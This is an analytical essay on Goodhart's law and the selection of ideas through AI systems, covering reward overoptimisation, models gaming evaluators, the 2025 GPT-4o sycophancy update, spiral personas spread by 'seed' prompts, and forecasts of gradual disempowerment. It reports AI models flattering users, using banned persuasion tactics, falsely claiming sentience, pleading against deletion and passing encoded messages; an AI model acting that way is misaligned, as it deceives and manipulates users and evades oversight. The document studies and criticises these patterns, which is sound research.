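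Instructions and good examples helped at first, but the benefit faded as training went on. In some cases, the model listed the prohibited tactics in its reasoning and then used them in its speech. Subtracting points for each misaligned tactic worked better and cut their number by more than half, but it made the models less persuasive than unrestricted training did. Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model worked best. Pressure tactics fell more than false claims. The same model acted as juror, counted the tactics and set the penalties, so some of the apparent improvement may come from tactics it failed to notice.

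Some simulated markets reward honesty. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents built on ten models chose content in a market. Telling them that their economic survival was at stake raised the rate of harmful choices by an average of 14.8 percentage points, yet the agents that behaved ethically earned more. The agents made harmful choices because they misjudged what would sell, and they did so from the first round rather than learning to from feedback. A model can therefore behave worse under competitive pressure even when competition rewards good behaviour, though selection would probably remove the harmful behaviour given enough time.

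### The rise and fall of true reward

El and Zou compared models before and after a single round of training. To see how Goodhart's law develops, researchers need to increase the optimisation pressure gradually and measure the target along the way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a method that has since become standard. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised a language model against a proxy, and tracked the scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

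The simplest form of optimisation they used is called best-of-n. The language model writes n answers, and only the one with the highest proxy score survives. The model itself does not change, so this is selection and nothing else. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the model's original behaviour, the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the proxy helps at first and $\beta$ how fast its errors catch up. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score climbs to 1 at $d = 2$, then falls, and is back where it started at $d = 4$. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has turned down. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with a logarithm in the second term.

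The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton could predict how high the gold score would get. A penalty on KL divergence made no measurable difference to the best gold score at a given amount of drift. This result fits the later proof by Kwa and colleagues that such penalties do not guarantee protection, though heavy tails may not be the cause here.

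Researchers still disagree about how general this curve is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same problem in several kinds of training and in selection among finished answers. It argues that strong optimisation systematically drives a model towards flaws that its evaluator cannot detect. It also reports that evaluators that reason before giving a score beat simpler ones in validation tests, but that this advantage often reverses once a model trains against them.

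*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) takes a more cautious view, and has the better argument. A proxy that overrates every answer by exactly ten points is badly wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting on it does no harm, however strong the selection. As selection gets stronger, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors are and not just on whether it has any.

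The amount of data matters too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work took the proxy as given and did not examine how far a model can safely drift when its proxy comes from a particular set of human preferences. It also reports that the inverted U appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

No study of retelling, music, tweets or feeds has traced such a curve in human culture. Milli and colleagues' comparison of ranked and chronological tweets comes closest, but two feeds give only two points, which many different curves would fit. Ranking made tweets slightly more welcome overall but political ones less so, so political content could be past its peak while the rest is not. Testing this would require several strengths of ranking, from none to extreme, with readers' judgements at each.

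### Documents rewritten for a ranker

Simulations can apply the repeated pressure that these human studies lack. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated many writers who keep adjusting their pages to suit a search engine built on a language model. The simulation started with real documents on six subjects, including shopping, news and debate, and ran for 20 rounds.

In each round, one model ranks the documents that answer a given query. The top 10 per cent of all documents count as winners. A statistical model then considers 25 features, including length, readability and citation density, and picks the five that best distinguish the winners. Another language model rewrites an average of about 29 per cent of the losing documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. It is instructed to keep the facts and invent nothing.

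In CHASE, each document inherits its own previous text, along with any features it has borrowed from the winners. No document dies out or multiplies, so all the change comes through the transmission term of the Price equation, as in a retelling chain. CHASE therefore models creators who study successful rivals, rather than rumours that drive one another out.

Gao, Su and colleagues used a separate model to score the documents' quality. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to score slightly higher. This correlation weakened in all six subjects, by 0.068 on average, ranging from 0.018 for books to 0.107 for general web pages, but was still positive at the end. When the researchers rewrote documents towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation hardly changed for shopping and debate, and fell about a third as much for news.

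The average quality of the documents barely changed, and for shopping it improved. It did not show the rise and fall that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found, but a high ranking became a less reliable sign of quality. The documents also hardly became more alike, although the "H" in CHASE stands for homogenisation.

Even the weaker correlation may be partly a side effect of the method. As documents move towards the winning profile, their distances from it vary less, and smaller differences are harder to correlate with anything. Rewriting documents towards random features would not reveal this effect, because it does not bring them closer to that profile.

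Quality probably held up in CHASE because the rewriter was never rewarded for a high ranking, so nothing trained it to cheat. A check of 3,472 rewrites found invented material in only 3.4 per cent, and the problem did not get worse over time. El and Zou also told their models to stay faithful to the source, but then trained them on the audience's choices. If the CHASE rewriters had learned from their own rankings, inventions might have accumulated.

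The ranker also stayed the same for all 20 rounds. A real search company would notice that people were gaming its ranker and change it, which could restore the link between rank and quality or lead people to game the new ranker.

### Selecting models by test scores

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates AI models that reproduce, unlike the documents in CHASE, which were rewritten. Models that do well on a safety test leave more descendants. Each model is a collection of "beliefs" rather than a real language model. Each belief has one number for how good it looks on the test and another for how much good it does in the world. A belief that looks good but does harm counts as deceptive.

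A model's score $F$ is the average of how good its beliefs look on the questions that bring them out. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.5 is about 1.1 times as likely to reproduce as one that scores 0.4 if $\beta$ is 1, and 4.5 times as likely if $\beta$ is 15. Children inherit all their parent's beliefs, though in some versions mutation swaps a few of these for others at random.

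In the simplest version, both numbers follow a normal distribution around zero with correlation $\rho$. The share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is then

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

which is 25 per cent if the test is worthless ($\rho = 0$) and about 10 per cent if $\rho$ is 0.8. With a worthless test, selection raised the deceptive share to 35 per cent. This is less sinister than it sounds. Selection removes beliefs that look bad, and half of those that look good are harmful. With a perfect test, deceptive beliefs disappeared.

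Without mutation, the strength of selection made little difference to where a population ended up, because selection can only choose among the models that exist at the start. Stronger selection mostly got the population to the same place sooner. Mutation changed this by supplying new beliefs. At the highest selection strength, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the models did no more good in the world. True value was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

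Eicher then tried to repair the test. Adding questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that had become common did not help and lowered true value. Gradually improving the evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining both measures with mutation worked best: the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, true value rose, and scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

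The simulation assumes two things that anyone defending the strong form of the analogy would have to prove. First, harm reduces a model's chance of reproducing only through the test, so nothing like illness or bankruptcy can remove a bad belief. Second, "improving the evaluators" means raising the correlation between looking good and doing good. Nobody knows how to do that on demand, which is much of the reason Goodhart's law is a problem.

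In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study a population where good conduct sometimes affects survival. In each generation, the environment rewards either completing a task or following a rule of conduct, and only the copies of an agent that chose the rewarded action reproduce. If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, an agent whose copies always choose the task will reproduce in most generations, but all of its copies will die the first time the environment rewards the rule.

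If a share $p$ of the copies choose the task, the long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

$$0.8 \ln p + 0.2 \ln(1 - p)$$

which is highest at $p = 0.8$. The most successful lineage therefore keeps a fifth of its copies on good conduct, though this means that each copy succeeds only 68 per cent of the time instead of 80. Selection preserves a mixture here because every copy faces the same risk at once. In the Price equation example, where copying rates never changed, outrage took over completely.

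The mixture matches whatever the environment rewards, so a manipulated environment would teach bad conduct as effectively as good. An agent that learns from experience can also lose good conduct if it later trains in an environment that rewards only task performance. This takes longer the more experience the agent has of being rewarded for good conduct, unless its memory is limited. Later experience can't weaken a fixed prohibition, but it also can't correct one that is wrong.

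## Case reports and forecasts of ideas spreading through AI models

In most of the training experiments, one language model judged another, but ChatGPT's users were the judges when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, in April 2025. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of an update that made its model sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

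OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as whether answers are correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

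Adding a reasonable signal can change which answer earns the higher reward. In an invented example, the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 6 and 9. If the total reward is the main signal plus $w$ times the thumbs signal, the flattering answer scores higher when $w$ exceeds 2/3.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. The company judged this trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also part of the new reward, so that part of the trial only checked whether training had raised the measure it was meant to raise. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

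This was ordinary proxy optimisation, with immediate approval as the proxy. It was not yet memetic selection, because flattery could become common without anyone copying a flattering answer. OpenAI changed one model, and its roughly 500 million weekly users met the new behaviour almost at once. OpenAI could also end the flattery by replacing the model, whereas nobody could have withdrawn the Southport rumour.

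### Spiral personas

Something closer to memetic selection was already happening on Reddit. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025) describes people who posted on behalf of AI personas, the characters that a model plays in conversation. These personas claimed to be self-aware and kept talking about spirals, recursion and awakening, so Lopez called them spiral personas.

Lopez found the cases by searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. In the typical case, a user announced in April 2025 that their AI had "awakened". By May the user was posting long manifestos that the persona had written, and described the two of them as a "dyad". Many then started a project together, such as a website or a campaign for AI rights. By July, some accounts were posting almost nothing that a human had written.

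Two kinds of text let personas spread. "Seeds" were short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. "Spores" were longer records of one persona, which let a user recreate it in a new conversation or in another company's model. Users shared both on forums and Discord servers, and some hoped to get their writing into the training data of future models. Users also pasted messages back and forth so that two personas could talk to each other. When Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, about half of the attempts produced such a persona.

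The seeds therefore varied, and both people and AI models passed them on. Selection also requires that some seeds spread further than others because of their content, which the survey did not measure.

Much of the resemblance between personas may have arisen without copying. Lopez thought that the main themes had arisen independently in most cases. One reason for thinking so was that users were upset to find that other people had the same supposedly private insights. *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 update for the organisation CivAI, adds that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, and that GPT-4o would take up the themes without a seed and with little encouragement. That sounds more like cultural attraction than copying. If thousands of people lead the same model into mystical conversation, they will get similar results, much as people who retell a ghost story may all end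 up with a lady in white. Comparing users who had seen a seed with users who hadn't would help to separate the two processes, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Counting cases and finding causes

A collection of this kind can't show how common spiral personas were. A thousand accounts would be one in 500,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, but that figure includes only people who posted publicly and whom one investigator found. It leaves out people with similar personas who told nobody. The sample is also bound to be full of evangelists, because the investigator found people through their evangelism.

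The estimates have shifted even within the sample. In September 2025 Lopez called the start of a joint project "a very consistent development", but the CivAI update puts it at about 30 per cent of cases. That is still high for something that takes so much effort, though it makes the five-stage story look less typical.

The causes are even harder to establish. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but there is no comparison group, so we can't tell whether these traits were more common than among other people who post about consciousness. The timing is more informative. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, so the 24 April update that made the model more flattering can't have started the rise. Lopez suspects an earlier update, on 27 March, and thinks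 that a new memory feature may have contributed.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, and about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking have since stopped posting this material, according to CivAI. This suggests that the model mattered, but other factors make the evidence less clear. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after protests (Fortune, 2026), and accounts sampled because they are unusually active tend to become less active later, whatever happens to the model.

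The private conversations are easier to study than their spread. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. Many participants came from a support group and others from news stories, so these rates describe severe cases and cannot be used to estimate rates for the average user. Claims of sentience were routine in these conversations, which is relevant to explaining why people spread the claims.

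### Flattery, vulnerability and altruism

The simplest alternative to a memetic explanation is that GPT-4o tended to flatter users and was good at producing vague spiritual prose. Some users paid attention to that prose, and the model produced more of it. On this account, the seeds and secret codes had no causal role. A commenter on a later essay about these personas argued this, citing as the best evidence that new cases seemed to stop forming at scale once GPT-4o was gone. If the texts had caused the spread, they should have spread widely in other models too. I find this fairly persuasive as an account of how cases began, but less so as an account of why they continued, since Lopez reports that most large models could sustain a persona once a user had brought it over from ChatGPT.

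Users' vulnerability could explain who was affected, but it doesn't explain the sudden rise in April by itself, because their illnesses and interests existed before 2025. The explanation would also have to include a change in the model.

The third explanation is misguided altruism. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* pointed out that someone who believed that posting odd texts would help a sentient being in danger might reasonably post them. The commenter compared calling such people infected to describing Christianity by its buildings and favourite words without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez replied that the hosts' motives don't settle whether a relationship is parasitic, since an ant with a fungus in its brain might feel wonderful too. Lopez also thought that many users acted partly from a sense of self-importance that the AI had encouraged.

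The commenter was right that an explanation needs the beliefs, but altruism is not really an alternative to selection. If people feel obliged to rescue a persona that says it is afraid of deletion, they will copy texts with that plea more than texts without it, which is a content bias. The altruism explanation makes a testable prediction: among seeds that work equally well, those that plead for help should spread further.

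### Sincere personas and harmful patterns

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) takes the word "parasite" literally enough to ask what parasitologists would expect. This first requires deciding what replicates. Lopez had treated the persona as the agent, but Douglas argues that the replicator is the pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. In this report's terms, the pattern is the cultural variant, and the model and the user are both hosts.

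A persona's sincerity is therefore poor evidence about the pattern that produces it. Suppose one text makes a chatbot say it is content to be switched off, and another makes it say it is terrified and ask the user to save its words. Users will save the second text more often. This can happen without anyone lying, and the terrified persona may recommend only kindness. The pattern still harms people if they lose sleep and friends over it. Douglas adds that selection could favour personas that appear to suffer, or even ones that do suffer. That makes their distress hard to interpret, but it is no reason to dismiss their arguments.

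Biologists expect the harm that a parasite does to depend on how it travels. A parasite that needs its host to stay active for a long time does badly if it cripples the host at once. Douglas applies this to four routes:

| Route | What the user has to do | Expected harm to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Long private relationship | Keep coming back for months | Low, and possibly a benefit |
| Posting on forums | Function long enough to post | Higher |
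| Text that enters training data | Upload it once | Highest |
| From one AI system to another | Nothing | Unclear, because nothing selects against it |

Forums complicate the pattern. A visibly unwell person makes a poor recruiter, but a public breakdown also attracts attention.

Suppose a gentle persona leads each user to recruit one new person a month for two years, while a harsh one leads each user to recruit three a month but wears them out after four months. Each user of the gentle persona recruits 24 people in total, compared with 12 for the harsh one, so the gentle persona should win if new recruits are scarce.

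While there are still plenty of people to recruit, though, the harsh persona spreads faster. Early recruits go on to recruit others, so the number of active users roughly doubles every month with the gentle persona and quadruples with the harsh one. The expectation of mildness therefore applies best to something that has stopped growing, but spiral personas were growing rapidly in April 2025.

### The predictions for late 2026

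Douglas's four predictions are more specific than is usual in writing about memes. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested them systematically, but there is some relevant evidence.

1. **Specialisation.** Within about a year, variants suited to private relationships should have become distinct from variants suited to Reddit or Discord, and should attract different people. Douglas considered this the easiest prediction to refute. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection, and if the same personas used several routes, it would count against the comparison with parasites. No survey has compared variants by route. The cases in the CivAI update often mix private attachment with public recruitment, but most of that material dates from before the prediction.

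2. **Convergence.** Features that help a pattern spread, such as a wish for continuity, advocacy for AI rights and requests to pass on seeds, should persist, while spirals and alchemical symbols should drift. The closest evidence is experimental. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, selected ideas for how well they spread among AI agents, which are models that act with some independence. Themes of consciousness, persistence and science-fiction role-play kept appearing, largely whatever the idea was about. That fits the first half of the prediction. The second half fared worse, because supposedly decorative words such as "resonance" and "echoes" kept coming back too. Another language model wrote the new versions, however, so the recurring style may reflect that model's associations as much as selection.

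3. **Evasion.** If companies suppressed these personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Lopez had already seen users' personas exchange encoded messages in 2025, before there was much suppression to evade. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning made agents almost immune, so at least one cheap defence exists. The prediction is about what happens after a defence has been in wide use for a while, and nobody has tracked that.

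4. **Divergence in harm.** Very mild and very severe cases should both persist while the middle thins out. Testing this would take a representative sample of users, since mild cases rarely come to anyone's attention. The 19 people in the chat-log study can't help, because the researchers chose them for having suffered harm.

A late test would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the main host of spiral personas, soon after the predictions were published. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that OpenAI retired the model again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If spiral personas are now rare and all alike, selection may always have been weak, or the variants may have lost the model that suited them before they had time to diverge. Douglas had warned that a niche phenomenon might go through too few generations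 for the differences to show.

### Writing that needs no selection

A commenter objected to Douglas that a language model can plan, whereas parasites can't and so rely on mutation and selection. If a model understood well enough what moves its readers, it could write a highly contagious text at the first attempt. Earlier experiments that trained models on simulated audiences show that persuasion can improve without any text passing from host to host.

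Douglas answered that design and selection work together. A model's planning may cover only a small part of what is possible, and selection among many half-understood attempts can find more, as it did with the preparation of manioc. Selection also has an advantage when people are on guard, because if companies learn to detect manipulative intentions, they will remove texts that a scheming model designed but not a sincere persona's text that happens to spread well. Douglas was very unsure about the balance between design and selection.

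The answer makes sense, but it weakens the predictions. Parasitology's predictions about how fast variants will adapt, and in what order, assume that they improve through many small steps. A model that can redesign a text in an afternoon might skip those steps. It might also combine features that suit several routes, whereas parasites tend to specialise.

Another commenter objected that models don't evolve by natural selection, because training produces their weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and computers copy those weights without errors. The objection would be good if the weights were the replicator, but it doesn't affect a claim about texts, which users edit, shorten and translate all the time.

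### Culture without human hosts

Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which makes a much larger forecast. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has stayed tolerable partly because ideas needed living people to hold them, and that AI could weaken this check. AI systems can produce stories, jokes and arguments, choose which ones people see, and serve as the audience for them. If an article recommends a poisonous diet, some of its human readers will fall ill, and others will hear about it and warn their friends. Models that summarise the article for other models don't get ill, so illness would not slow its spread among them.

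The size of the effect depends on how models treat harmful variants compared with people. Suppose that in each round people leave 0.5 copies of a harmful variant for every existing one, while models leave 1.5. If models make up a share $a$ of all hosts and everyone mixes evenly, the average is

$$0.5(1-a) + 1.5a = 0.5 + a$$

The variant dies out while models are fewer than half of the hosts, and grows once they are more than half. The reverse could also happen. If people leave 1.2 copies and models, trained by their developers to be careful, leave 0.2, the variant grows in an all-human population and shrinks once models exceed a fifth of the hosts. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that harmful ideas spread less well among agents than benign ones, and that newer, more capable models tended to be more resistant. This is mildly encouraging, though they measured harm by an idea's content, such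 as advocating AI supremacy, and not by its effect on human readers.

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that if AI systems produce and test variants much faster than people do, societies may have too little time to learn which ones to distrust. A village might have taken a generation to discover that a remedy didn't work, but new remedies also arrived slowly.

*Memetic Capture* divides the process into three displacements. Machines first displace people as producers, because the machines' work is cheaper and easier to personalise, and then as selectors, because software decides what reaches whom. In the third, which the paper considers the deepest, AI companions, therapists and debating partners replace the people with whom we work out what we value. The paper also argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice, because people know when they have lost a job but may feel no loss when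 a culture has changed what they want.

Both works use the same small example. In February 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat drew out a volatile persona called Sydney, which declared its love for some of them and threatened others. Journalists and users published the conversations, the texts entered the training data of later models, and people could then get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. *Memetic Capture* exaggerates when it describes this as a strain that the AI training loop spread without humans, because people provoked the persona, wrote the articles, collected the data and asked the later models to play the part. The ability to play Sydney on request is also weak evidence of infection, since the same models can play other characters, such as Hamlet.

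*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) provides 4,536 texts for measuring how much of Sydney persists in later models. In these texts, 12 models tell children's fairy tales with a hidden message about relationships between humans and AIs. One set uses Bing's original leaked instructions and another uses none, so readers can look for Sydney's manner in tales that were written without a prompt for it.

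### Objections to the forecast

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson calls the point about human hosts a great one. His main objection is that people would still control demand. Even if AI writes nearly everything, culture will have to please humans to make money as long as they own nearly all the wealth. He expects people exploited by addictive content to visibly do badly and lose status, while those who choose better do well and are copied by others. He thinks the forecast is convincing only if it assumes that AI is misaligned or that a few people hold most of the power.

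The argument about demand is weaker than it looks, because culture helps shape what people want. People who grew up with flattering AI companions may buy more of them. Copying people who flourish is a better safeguard, but like other checks on harmful variants, it works best when the harm is quick and visible. It would work faster against a persona that ruins someone in three months than against one that makes a whole generation slightly lonelier.

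Davidson also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response, with help from AI. *Memetic Capture*, however, implies that people may not notice the problem. Taken strictly, that argument is too convenient, because it counts both complaints and their absence as evidence for the theory. The paper also overstates its main precedent by saying that recommendation algorithms have been shown to shift elections, when the field experiments on feeds found small, mixed or no effects on attitudes.

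It does propose a measurement, an index of human influence on culture. One component is the share of people's social time that they spend with other people:

$$\pi_r = \frac{\text{time with people}}{\text{time with people} + \text{time with AI}}$$

Someone who spends two hours a day with friends and one with a chatbot scores 0.67 on this index. If they give up the chatbot and see their friends for only one hour, their score rises to 1, though they have become more isolated. *Memetic Capture* proposes that regulators act when such scores fall, which would give companies a strong incentive to raise them in the easiest way, so Goodhart's law applies to this index as much as to engagement.

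Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes things worse. In its forecast, society slides towards disaster without the strikes, movements, bans or quarrels that have usually followed new technology. Jedlička expects conflict to start early, because people act on what they think AI will do as well as on what it has done. That conflict could reverse the slide or lead different countries down different paths, and the forecast includes neither possibility.

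The history of GPT-4o partly supports this objection. Testers had only a vague sense that something was off before the update was released, but the problem became clear within days of the release, partly from users' feedback, and OpenAI reversed the update in less than a week. Some people with spiral personas recovered when the AI told too blatant a lie or, in one account that CivAI quotes, when a newer model challenged the story. But the largest organised resistance was to losing GPT-4o. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it, according to Small, and an OpenAI employee remarked that many of the messages asking for its return had clearly been written by GPT-4o.

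The forecast also depends on how ideas move between AI systems, and there is little evidence about this outside the laboratory. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, suggests that ideas may have spread from agent to agent in a 2026 security incident without any agent copying itself in full. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge that the risk from such spread is real but currently limited.
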